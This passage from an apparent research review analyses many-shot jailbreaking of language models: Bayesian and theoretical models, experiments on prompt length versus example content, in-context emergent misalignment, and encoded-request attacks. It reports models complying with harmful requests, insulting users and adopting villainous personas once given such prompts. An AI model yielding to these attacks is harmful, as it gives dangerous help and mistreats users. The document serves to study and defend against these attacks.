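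Arora and colleagues then fitted the Bayesian law to seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 16.3% of the mean probability, compared with 16.8% for the power law, 16.4% for the bounded power law and 16.0% for a logistic curve. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. When they fitted all four to the first 5% of each curve from the artificial sequences and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law did best, with an error of 4.9% against 6.2% for the power law. They conclude that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how language models behave, but they do not claim to have proved it.

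The errors differed greatly between tasks, which the averages do not show. For Llama 3.1 405B, the Bayesian law's error was around 1% on yes-or-no personality questions but 35% on harmful requests. For Gemma 2B it was 121% on harmful requests, so the typical error was larger than the quantity being predicted. The other three laws did about as badly for these two models. All four therefore describe the mildest behaviour well and the dangerous behaviour poorly, even though the harmful-request test was simplified to measure only the probability of a fixed compliant opening.

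Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B to see what instruction tuning changes. The instruct version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour out. They interpret this as evidence that the tuning changes only the prior, not the model's ability to learn the behaviour from examples.

Their own fitted values are less clear-cut. On harmful requests, the efficiency was 0.035 in the instruct version and 0.015 in the base version, but on the three personality tests the instruct version's efficiency was less than half the base version's. The per-example probabilities also changed, so efficiency alone does not measure how strong each shot is. Still, instruction tuning seems to have changed more than the prior. The comparison covers only one model size, so it cannot show whether instruction tuning works differently on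 larger models.

### When later examples count for less

Bayesian updating can also be reconciled with long attacks if each new shot counts for less than the one before. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models this by adding to the logarithm of the prior odds an evidence term that grows with the number of shots raised to a power below one. The probability of the behaviour then follows an S-shaped curve, hardly moving at first, rising quickly around 50%, and then levelling off.

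The number of shots an attack needs depends heavily on how quickly the evidence from each added shot diminishes. If total evidence grows with the square root of the number of shots, the attack that needed 20 shots at *r* = 2 needs about 400, and the one that needed 10 at *r* = 4 needs about 100. Cutting the prior a thousandfold then adds about 500 shots in the first case and 125 in the second, instead of 10 and 5. Lowering the prior is therefore a much better defence than the simple odds formula suggests. Differences in evidence per shot also matter more, since doubling log *r* cuts the number of shots to a quarter rather than a half. If larger models do extract more from each example, slower updating would widen the gap between them and smaller models.

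Bigelow and colleagues tested their theory on five sets of personality questions, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. They varied the number of examples and also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the language model's internal activations to push it towards or away from a behaviour. In their theory, steering changes the prior and examples supply evidence, so their effects should add in log odds. The theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the language model's actual probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit. The theory could also predict how many examples it would take for the behaviour to change suddenly.

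That is strong support for the shape of the curve. The theory also had to get the effect of steering right, which is a harder test than fitting one curve at a time. But the test again used yes-or-no questions, and the two other language models in the study were about the same size as Llama 3.1 8B. A good fit also doesn't mean that models reason as Bayesians. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites work showing that in-context learning violates the consistency that true Bayesian updating requires.

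### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) used similar reasoning to prove a theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Under their assumptions, if safety training makes a behaviour rare but doesn't eliminate it, some prompt will bring it out, though that prompt may have to be longer if the training is better.

They give every sentence a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good behaviour, and split the model's output into an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

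P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt, and has nothing to do with the exponent of the power law. The theorem assumes that the ill-behaved part stays bad whatever the prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. It also assumes that the two parts remain distinguishable. However much text from the ill-behaved part the prompt already contains, the next sentence from that part must favour P₋ over P₊ by more than a fixed amount β, measured as the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Then for any small ε there is a prompt with a length of

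(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε.

The weight α corresponds to the prior, and β to log *r*. With α at one in a million, β = log 2 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 29 sentences. That is more than the 20 shots in the earlier calculation because the theorem requires nearly complete control of the model, while 20 shots only bring the odds to even.

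The most questionable assumption is that β never shrinks. If the two parts of the model start to agree as the prompt fills with bad text, each new example supplies less evidence than the last. Wolf and colleagues allow for this in an appendix, where β falls as a power law and the required prompt length depends differently on α. Bigelow and colleagues found slower updating, which suggests that this version may be more realistic.

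The theorem is also limited because it covers only the next sentence, and a harmful answer is usually much longer. Its proof builds the prompt by sampling from the ill-behaved part of the model, which an attacker cannot separate from the rest. However, the prompt length it gives is an upper limit, so shorter prompts may work.

A related theorem in the same paper covers conversations. If the model refuses early on, its refusals become part of the prompt and count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the attacker has to supply more text to outweigh them. Many-shot jailbreaking avoids this because the attacker writes the assistant's turns as well as the user's.

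Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract the model's real ill-behaved part, so they fine-tuned a copy to show an undesirable trait, such as disagreeableness, and used its output as the prompt. The original model took on the trait after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted from their estimates of α and β. So the theory works for mild traits, but this attack was much shorter than the hundreds of examples it can take to get dangerous information.

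Wolf and colleagues also estimated that β was about five times smaller in the pretrained model, before any safety training. If this is right, safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so each bad sentence in the prompt counts for more. These effects could cancel out. Lowering α from one in a hundred to one in ten billion makes log(1/α) five times larger, and a fivefold increase in β would return that part of the prompt length to its original value. They call this a conjecture. It conflicts with the conclusion of Arora and colleagues that tuning changes only the prior, although the two papers estimate their quantities differently.

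The theorem applies to any model that meets its assumptions, regardless of size, and the experiments used only one model size, so neither shows whether larger models are easier to jailbreak than smaller ones. Answering that would require measuring how α and β change with size.

### Examples as temporary training

Another theory is that the examples act as a brief course of training whose effect lasts only as long as the prompt. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for a fixed harmful request while adding harmful examples before it. With one example, the activations were among those typical of harmful requests. With 2, 4 and 8 examples, they moved progressively closer to those typical of harmless requests, and by 16 they were among them.

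Chen and colleagues argue that processing the examples has much the same effect as slightly adjusting the weights in the direction that fine-tuning on those examples would move them. Their derivation is an approximation for small shifts, but the shift they observed was large enough to move the request from one region to another. Their formula also divides the combined effect of the examples by the number of examples, so if all the examples push in a similar direction, 16 push no further than one unless the step size also grows. The measurements therefore explain more convincingly than the formula why more shots make the attack stronger. Neither shows how model size affects the attack, because the two models are nearly the same size.

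An experiment without language shows that the effect depends little on personas or knowledge of harm. In *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning Through Finetuning*, Wilcoxson, Svendgård and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict points on a curve from examples of other points. They then fine-tuned a model never to predict a value above 0.5, as a stand-in for refusing. When the prompt contained points above this limit, the model started to exceed it again, and did so more as the number of those points grew.

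Wilcoxson and colleagues varied model size only in the reverse task, where models without such training had to learn the limit from examples in the prompt. The smallest of the three models did much worse than the other two, which both did well. This suggests that a model must reach a certain size to learn from such examples, but gives no sign that vulnerability keeps rising above that size.

### Larger models and contradictory examples

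The most direct evidence on the effect of model size comes from harmless tasks in which the examples contradict what a model learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models classification tasks, such as labelling reviews as positive or negative. Each prompt included 16 examples per label, with the labels reversed. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below the 50% expected from random guessing.

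Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meanings of the labels, and their accuracy often stayed at or above 50% even when every example was labelled wrongly. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. Larger models presumably have stronger associations to overcome, so the opposite result was possible. In Bayesian terms, the extra weight they gave to the examples more than made up for a less favourable prior.

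Google's PaLM models are more informative about the effect of size than OpenAI's, which also differ in other ways. The PaLM models have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and share the same training data and procedure. The larger ones followed reversed labels more readily, and accuracy fell as low as 31%. When Jerry Wei and colleagues separately tested arbitrary words as labels, larger models also gained more from each added example in all three families tested. This resembles the larger exponents in the Claude 2.0 family, though the measure here was accuracy.

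Size alone was not enough. The largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, dropped to the level of guessing when all the labels were reversed, but not clearly below it. Instruction tuning also counteracted the effect of size. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained further on tasks phrased as instructions, did not fall below guessing at any size.

Yet Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning arbitrary labels, by 9.6 percentage points at the smallest model size. Instruction tuning had made the models better at learning from examples but had also made their existing associations harder to override. This weakens the argument that whatever improves in-context learning must also make a model easier to jailbreak, although the tasks tested were harmless.

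Training can also make models more responsive to examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning models on tasks with arbitrary labels, so that they learn to rely on the examples. Models of every size tuned this way followed reversed labels much better than instruction-tuned models did, although their training had included no reversed labels. Developers therefore partly determine, perhaps without intending to, how easily examples override a model's habits.

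Later work on small models agrees with the results of Jerry Wei and colleagues. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* argues that such models cannot reverse the meanings of labels through examples alone, and cites earlier evidence that some associations from pretraining survive any number of examples. If refusals persisted in the same way, the power law for an attack would have a floor well above zero. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found a direction in the activations of Qwen3 models that strengthened their response to labels. Adding it raised the models' preference for the label by 1.75 units of log-probability at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.95 at 1.7 billion and 1.11 at 8 billion, so this part of the mechanism did not grow steadily with model size.

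A refusal may be easier or harder to override than the meaning of a word, since it comes from safety training and covers many kinds of request. Flan-PaLM's extra training also taught it to carry out tasks, not to refuse them. But the Claude 2.0 models had all been trained with reinforcement learning, and the larger ones still learned faster from examples of bad behaviour, so any resistance from that training did not cancel the effect of size.

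## Experiments separating prompt length from the content of the examples

All of these theories assume that the content of the examples matters. But every added example also makes the prompt longer, so Anil and colleagues increased the number of examples and the prompt length together. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) considered it unclear whether the attack becomes more effective because the number of bad examples grows or because models with longer context windows are more susceptible. A given model may also refuse less reliably as its prompt gets longer, whatever the prompt contains. If so, harmless text would help an attacker about as much as harmful examples, and the power law in the number of shots would describe the effect of length.

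### Prompts of equal length with different fillings

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of text and measured how often a model complied with a harmful request at the end. They tested Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion. They used 50 requests that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o had all refused when the prompt contained no examples. GPT-4o judged the responses.

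Each test ran five times, with the examples in a different order each time. All five runs used the same 50 requests, so repeating the test gives little information about how results would differ on other requests. With 50 requests, the sampling error for a rate near 50% is about plus or minus 14 percentage points.

To vary the number of shots without changing the length, the researchers built sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful question-and-answer pairs, each adding up to about 128,000 tokens. The pairs in the smallest set were therefore about 16 times as long as those in the largest. Success rates for Llama 3.1 70B, with the number of shots in brackets, were:

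| Prompt length in tokens | Long pairs | Medium pairs | Short pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 61% (2) | 4% (8) | 62% (32) |
| 8,000 | 6% (8) | 2% (32) | 68% (128) |
| 32,000 | 2% (32) | 4% (128) | 23% (512) |
| 64,000 | 3% (64) | 4% (256) | 31% (1,024) |
| 128,000 | 88% (128) | 85% (512) | 80% (2,048) |

Kim and colleagues conclude that length matters more than the number of shots. The bottom row supports this, since a sixteenfold difference in the number of shots hardly changed the result there. But at 8,000 tokens, 128 short pairs succeeded 68% of the time and 8 long ones only 6%. For this model, the conclusion holds at the far end of the context window, but much less clearly at shorter lengths.

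The table also shows that success falls and then rises again as the prompt gets longer. With ordinary in-context learning, it would be expected to rise steadily. Kim and colleagues link the fall to earlier findings that models use the middle of a long prompt poorly.

The late rise is harder to interpret. The experiments included no lengths between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, and 128,000 is about the most these models can accept. The models may be malfunctioning near the limit of their context windows instead of gradually losing the ability to refuse. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model with a much longer window, showed no comparable jump. It complied 32% of the time with 128 harmful shots and 31% with 512.

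### Harmless and meaningless text

The other fillings included harmless question-and-answer pairs, an equal mix of harmless and harmful pairs, published essays, and *lorem ipsum*, the dummy Latin that designers use as placeholder text. At the full 128,000 tokens, the success rates were:

| Filling | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful pairs | 0% | 0% | 85% | 87% | 14% | 4% |
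| Half harmful, half harmless | 0% | 0% | 68% | 50% | 1% | 13% |
| Harmless pairs | 2% | 2% | 33% | 71% | 4% | 3% |
| Dummy Latin in pairs | 5% | 4% | 76% | 10% | 12% | 3% |
| Dummy Latin as prose | 7% | 5% | 95% | 18% | 27% | 7% |
| Essays | 9% | 0% | 15% | 68% | 16% | 9% |

Llama 70B answered dangerous questions more often after pages of dummy Latin than after hundreds of harmful examples. In-context learning of harmful behaviour can't explain this result, because a model can't learn from dummy Latin that it should answer dangerous questions.

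The content still made a large difference. An equally long prompt of essays succeeded only 15% of the time on the same model, while on Qwen 7B the essays succeeded far more often than the Latin. With ordinary question-and-answer pairs, the success rate on Llama 70B was 85% when all the pairs were harmful, 68% when half were, and 33% when none were. This ordering fits the Bayesian account. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) extends that account to models that process images as well as text, and derives that harmless examples should count as evidence against the harmful behaviour.

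In shorter prompts, the order was reversed. A single harmless pair raised the success rate on Llama 70B from 3% to 83%, compared with 47% for a single harmful pair. With 16 pairs, the rate was 57% for harmless pairs and 0% for harmful ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models pick up a general tendency to respond, regardless of what the examples are about. That would still be in-context learning, but of a broader lesson than Anil and colleagues had in mind. It could explain why harmless questions and answers help an attacker, but not why plain prose does.

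They also found no consistent advantage for any topic or mixture of topics, unlike Anil and colleagues. The averages hide some variation here too. At full length on Llama 70B, examples about discrimination succeeded 43% of the time and examples about crime succeeded 100% of the time, a gap too large to be sampling error.

### How much the opening instruction contributed

Every prompt in the main experiments opened with an instruction that told the model to take on a role without its usual restrictions. This instruction is itself a jailbreak attempt, separate from the filling. With no filling, it got Qwen 14B to comply with 36% of the requests.

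Kim and colleagues also tried an ordinary instruction to be helpful, followed by harmful examples. All six models then resisted almost completely up to 64 shots, and the early rise disappeared. At full length, the attack success rate still reached 92% on Qwen 7B, 78% on Llama 70B and 22% on Qwen 14B, but stayed below 5% on the other three.

The late rise therefore doesn't depend on the manipulative instruction, at least when the examples are harmful, though the early rise apparently does. The fall after the early rise may be partly due to the instruction losing influence as more text separates it from the final request. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that a protective instruction similarly became less effective as padding grew, and eventually did worse than no instruction.

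All the published results for harmless and meaningless filler come from the runs with the manipulative instruction. They show that such filler can make a model more likely to obey an instruction to drop its restrictions. The experiment does not show whether dummy Latin would also make a model less likely to refuse a plain harmful request.

Kim and colleagues note that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking, so these models had learned to withstand harmful examples. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction tuning, behaved much more as the original theory predicts. Harmful examples made it comply more and harmless ones did not, but tuning reversed this pattern. The success of harmless filling on the tuned Llama models may therefore reflect gaps in their training more than how in-context learning works.

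### Success rates and more examples

Kim and colleagues measured success rates because they distrust the negative log-likelihood, which tends to fall as the context grows even without an attack. In Llama 3.1 8B, the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers fell steadily as shots were added, while the success rate stayed near zero. The two measures need not conflict, since an attack can make harmful answers more likely long before the model starts to produce them.

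The choice of measure does not fully explain the disagreement with Anil and colleagues, who also recorded rising success rates on Claude 2.0. The examples may explain more of it, because Kim and colleagues took theirs from public datasets, which may have been in the models' training data, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new ones.

Results for Llama 3.1 8B support this suspicion. In *PANDAS*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) used uncensored models to write new examples and found that ordinary many-shot jailbreaking succeeded on 3% of 520 requests with 8 shots, 45% with 64 and 42% with 128. Kim and colleagues recorded 0% for the same model with 128 or more medium-length harmful examples. The two studies used different requests and judges, and Ma and colleagues counted a success if any of three attempts worked, which raised their figures. But these differences alone are unlikely to explain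 the gap between 0% and 45%.

The attack did not improve between 64 and 128 shots. The small drop is within sampling error, although a second set of requests showed a similar one. Ma and colleagues suggest that models of this size may retain too little of a long prompt, or that safety training may have targeted attacks with a particular number of shots. Either could produce a plateau even if the earlier gains came from in-context learning.

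Ackerman and Panickssery describe many-shot jailbreaking as a general phenomenon in models with sufficient size and context length. That description now looks too broad for models released after developers learned of the attack. Whether more examples help the attack seems to depend on how the developer trained the model, where the examples came from, and how many there are.

### Refusals in long documents and conversations

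Studies of everyday long inputs have found mixed evidence that length alone weakens refusals. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 problematic instructions, each accompanied by a related document of about 5,400 words on average. Every model gave safe responses less often with the document than without it, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 74% to 40%.

Part of this fall comes from the scoring. To pass a test with a document, a model had to respond safely both when the instruction came before the document and when it came after, while a test without a document required only one safe response. If failures were independent, a model that was safe 74% of the time would pass both tests only 55% of the time, even if the document had no effect. The remaining drop for GPT-4o is substantial. For Llama 3.1 70B, which went from 56% to 26%, the scoring rule could account for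 most of the decline.

Lu and colleagues then compared random words, unrelated documents and relevant documents of the same length. All four models in this test were least safe with relevant documents. Random words and unrelated documents had similar effects.

Llama models became steadily less safe as the document got longer. GPT-4o and its smaller version became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. Since the most relevant words were added first, GPT-4o's pattern suggests that the document's content affected its safety more than the length did.

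More recent models refuse more reliably in long prompts when the harmful request is stated explicitly. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, hid 100 harmful requests in harmless text and asked 15 models a neutral question about the whole text. The average share of safe responses was 100% with no added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. At 64,000 tokens, fourteen of the models stayed above 90%, while Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%. The scoring was lenient, because a response counted as unsafe only if it completely fulfilled the request. But the concentration of failures in one model suggests that length alone does not reliably stop models from refusing.

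In tests on agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, adding random text raised one model's refusal rate and lowered another's. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) placed up to 200,000 tokens of random text after a harmful task in *When Refusals Fail*. GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to around 10% according to the paper's abstract, but to half its original level according to the main text.

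Grok refused less often but did no more harm, because it was also losing the ability to complete tasks. Its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. An attack needs a prompt long enough to weaken refusals but short enough for the model to remain competent, and for some models that range of lengths may be narrow or not exist.

Long conversations resemble many-shot jailbreaking more closely, since the model's own earlier answers stay in the prompt. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe responses fell from nearly all to about 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation. It did not recover when the simulated user's messages became less harmful. Earlier unsafe responses may have served as examples for later ones, but the paper does not claim that accumulated context was the only cause.

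In all this work, a longer prompt usually also makes the harmful part a smaller share of the whole, so the two effects are hard to separate. *LongGuard* (2026) proposes a way to separate them when testing safety filters. One set of prompts surrounds an unsafe passage with harmless text, and another repeats the unsafe passage until it fills the same length. A study of a model's own refusals would need a similar control before it could attribute a failure to refuse to prompt length.

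### Larger models and longer windows

Kim and colleagues warn of a trade-off between capability and safety because they found larger models more vulnerable to meaningless text. In the Llama family, the 70B model was by far the easiest to attack at full prompt length, but it was the only large Llama model tested, and the 3B and 8B models hardly differed. Among the Qwen models, the smallest was the most vulnerable to four of the six fillings in the table, and the largest was never the most vulnerable.

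The effect of model size also depends on prompt length. With 8,000 tokens of essays, attack success rose with size in both families, from 22% to 44% to 91% in Llama and from 2% to 19% to 29% in Qwen. With 128,000 tokens, it fell with size in Qwen, from 68% to 16% to 9%. Because success rises and falls at different lengths in different models, a test at one length can show it increasing or decreasing with model size.

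Lu and colleagues found instead that, with documents attached, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were both safer than the small models in their families, although without documents both had been less safe than those models. Their larger size seems to have limited how much long inputs reduced their safety. Larger models in the commercial families showed no such clear advantage.

These experiments do not show whether training for a longer context window makes a model easier to attack at the same prompt length, which is the other half of the question Howe and colleagues raised. All six of Kim and colleagues' main models had a 128,000-token context window, so their results cannot separate the effect of window length from that of prompt length.

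Some indirect evidence suggests that training with long, informative contexts could make models easier to attack through their prompts. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, fine-tuned Qwen 3 models of several sizes on exam questions with eight documents attached, varying only how many came from the same subject as the question. Models trained with more same-subject documents made better use of helpful documents but were also more easily misled by ones supporting a wrong answer.

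A model that has learned to rely on its prompt might likewise give more weight to harmful examples. But Uzunoglu and colleagues did not test refusals, and this experiment varied the relevance of the documents while keeping their number the same. A closer test would be to attack short-window and long-window versions of one model with the same few dozen examples. Uzunoglu and colleagues point to two open families with such versions, Phi-3 and OLMo 3. But the long-window versions received extra training, so a difference in vulnerability might not come from the window.

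### What in-context learning still explains

Some of the original results are very hard to explain by prompt length alone. Claude 2.0 insulted users who had asked innocent questions. There was no refusal for a long prompt to weaken, so the insults must have come from the examples.

The yes-or-no personality questions support the same conclusion. A model that had lost its safety training and answered at random would give the psychopathic answer only half the time, but all five models came to give it nearly every time. The comparison of model sizes in the Claude 2.0 family is apparently based on these questions, so the new experiments do little to weaken in-context learning as an explanation for its results.

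For dangerous requests, the explanation is weaker. Learning from the examples probably accounts for much of the rise from 8 to 64 shots that Ma and colleagues measured, since those prompts were short compared with the model's context window. Llama 70B's response to dummy Latin near the end of its window suggests another kind of failure, which may add to the effect of the examples. A larger model that is jailbroken by a very long prompt may therefore be learning faster from the examples, or it may be failing for an unrelated reason. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to test models of several sizes on prompts filled with harmful and harmless text, using an ordinary instruction and keeping the prompts well below the window's limit.

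## Other experiments in which more capable models were easier to attack

Like many-shot jailbreaking, other attacks exploit abilities that developers want their models to have. A model that can read unusual text can also read a harmful request written that way, and one that follows instructions well may follow those an attacker has planted in a document. If greater capability makes models easier to attack through their prompts, the effect should appear in these attacks too.

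### Bad examples that spread to unrelated answers

Anil and colleagues got Claude 2.0 to insult people who had asked innocent questions by putting insults in the prompt, which the model copied. Fine-tuning can cause kinds of bad behaviour that the training examples don't show. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave misaligned (harmful or unethical) answers to questions unrelated to programming. They could not get the same effect by putting examples in a prompt instead.

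Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, got misaligned answers from models in the Gemini, Kimi K2, Grok and Qwen families by putting bad examples from a single narrow subject in the prompt. With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of the answers to harmless, unrelated questions were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject. The effect appeared with as few as two examples. Larger models were typically more susceptible, and explicit reasoning before the answer did not reliably prevent the effect.

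Outside many-shot jailbreaking, this is the closest match to the trend in the Claude 2.0 family, and it covers more developers. But the results range from 1% to 24% at the same number of examples, so factors other than size could also matter considerably. Google also doesn't publish the sizes of its main Gemini models, so outsiders can only rank them.

Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between a model's safety training and its tendency to follow its context. To test this, they told models to put safety first, which made misaligned answers less common, or to put the context first, which made them more common. Both results fit the explanation, but most rival explanations would predict them too, since telling a model to follow a context full of bad answers amounts to asking for more. The explanation also accounts for the effect of size only if, as models grow, their tendency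 to follow the context increases faster than the strength of their safety training.

"Following the context" can mean several things, because a prompt can contain bad answers without inviting the model to imitate them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, separated the two. They presented the same eight pieces of bad advice to Gemini 3.1 Pro either as an assistant's earlier answers or as excerpts from documents. They did this with ten sets of advice about risky investments and ten about extreme sports, and asked 64 questions after each set. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers. The shares of misaligned answers were:

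| Subject of the advice | All 64 questions, as assistant's answers | All 64 questions, as documents | 35 unrelated questions, as assistant's answers | 35 unrelated questions, as documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 30.6% | 0.6% | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.4% | 1.4% |

None of the 35 unrelated questions involves money, danger, health or crime, so the model was not just repeating the advice. Adding an instruction to continue in the same manner made the documents harmful too, raising the rate on unrelated questions to 54%. The same instruction had no effect when the documents contained sound advice.

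These results fit the Bayesian account, since a document by someone else is little evidence of how the assistant behaves. Betley and colleagues saw something similar in base models fine-tuned on insecure code, which gave misaligned answers 58% of the time when they replied under the label of an assistant and 6% of the time when they replied under the label of a second user.

### Which models are susceptible

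Liu and colleagues found a clear effect in Gemini and Grok, a weaker one in Kimi K2.5, and none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. Since some frontier models were highly susceptible and others not at all, capability alone does not make a model vulnerable to this attack. The developers' training probably accounts for much of the difference.

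Liu and colleagues found no effect in Qwen3.5, but Afonin and colleagues found one in the Qwen family. The two studies used different prompts and may have used different Qwen models. Liu and colleagues' judge also missed some misaligned answers. A human checked 80 answers from their later experiments, chosen to include many difficult cases, and agreed with all 14 that the judge had flagged but found 20 more misaligned answers. The checks concentrated on Gemini and Grok, so the judge may have overlooked weak effects in other models.

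More examples did not always strengthen the effect. In Gemini, it was strongest with two to eight examples about investments and weakened in longer prompts, as the model refused more often. A safety-trained model may detect an attack more easily when the prompt contains a long run of bad answers. If so, which of two models is easier to attack could depend on the number of examples, as it did for GPT-4 and Vicuna.

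Harmless examples can have a similar effect. In 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues in the MATS research programme filled prompts with individually harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, each presented as an answer from the assistant. After about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 out of 100 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell less, from about 91 to 74.

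Llama 3.3 70B changed after the fewest facts, Qwen3-Next 80B needed more, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant. This is weak evidence against Afonin and colleagues, who would predict the reverse order, because the models come from three developers and their total parameter counts are a poor guide to their relative size. Llama uses all its parameters for each token, while the Qwen and GPT-OSS models use only a small part of theirs, so Llama is the largest by parameters used per token.

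The ranking also depended on the character. GPT-4.1's answers stayed better aligned than Llama's as the Hitler facts accumulated. But with facts about the villainous version of the Terminator, a film character, GPT-4.1 gave evil responses 44% of the time after one example, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32. A test with one character would therefore be weak evidence of which model is more susceptible in general.

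Three other sets of facts, about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds, produced essentially no change with up to 90 examples, although earlier researchers had changed models' behaviour by fine-tuning on them. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt work only when they point to a character the model learned well in pretraining. This might explain why Betley and colleagues failed with insecure code, which may point less clearly to a particular kind of assistant than reckless advice does.

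### Larger models do not always follow the prompt more closely

The idea that larger models give more weight to their prompts also has mixed support on harmless tasks. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a public contest they ran to find tasks that models do worse on as they get larger, which they defined as being trained with more compute. They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11.

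In one winning task, a model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking. In the examples, every good bet wins and every bad one loses, but in the final question a good bet loses or a bad one wins. Each example is correct, but together they suggest that a bet was worth taking if it won. Larger models tended to do worse, as one would expect if they were quicker to pick up the misleading pattern.

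Another winning task is evidence for the opposite conclusion. The prompt redefines a familiar symbol, for instance by setting π to 462, and includes a question that depends on the new meaning. In every model family, the largest model did worse than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on what the prompt tells them.

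This seems to contradict Jerry Wei and colleagues, who found that larger models follow reversed labels more readily. But their prompts contained 16 examples of each label, while a redefinition is a single statement. In Bayesian terms, a larger model could have both a stronger prior and a larger update from each example, so it would keep its usual behavior after one sentence but change it after many examples.

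### Disguised requests

The argument that capability can outpace safety training predates many-shot jailbreaking. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which the safe response conflicts with the other two goals.

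The other reason, mismatched generalization, has more to do with scale. Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, and the text is more varied, so a model learns to do many things that its safety training does not cover. For example, it may have seen enough of an unusual encoding on the internet to read instructions written in it, but its safety training probably contained no refusals of such instructions, so it has not learned to refuse them.

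Alexander Wei and colleagues argue that scaling up will not fix competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what developers train the model to do. Scaling may make mismatched generalization worse, because larger models can interpret more kinds of unusual text. They conclude that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A simple filter could miss a request that the model can interpret.

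They tested attacks based on these two ideas against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' safety tests. This is good evidence that the weaknesses existed, but three models from two developers are too few to show how the weaknesses change with model size. When requests were undisguised, GPT-4 was safer than the less capable GPT-3.5. OpenAI reported that it responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often.

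Whether scale widens the gap depends on how well refusals carry over to unfamiliar kinds of text. The gap grows if a larger model gets better at reading an encoding but treats encoded requests differently from plain ones. However, a larger model may also get better at recognising that an encoded request means the same thing as a plain one, in which case its refusals may carry over without extra training. Alexander Wei and colleagues say only that scaling may make the problem worse if developers don't broaden safety training as well. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls their account a prominent hypothesis and adds that researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail under certain attacks.

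Recent research on attacks provides some evidence on both sides. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that older models produced only gibberish in response to disguised requests, while newer ones could follow them. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) found that a disguise taught with a single example worked on a model with 27 billion parameters, and that further examples led to more refusals.

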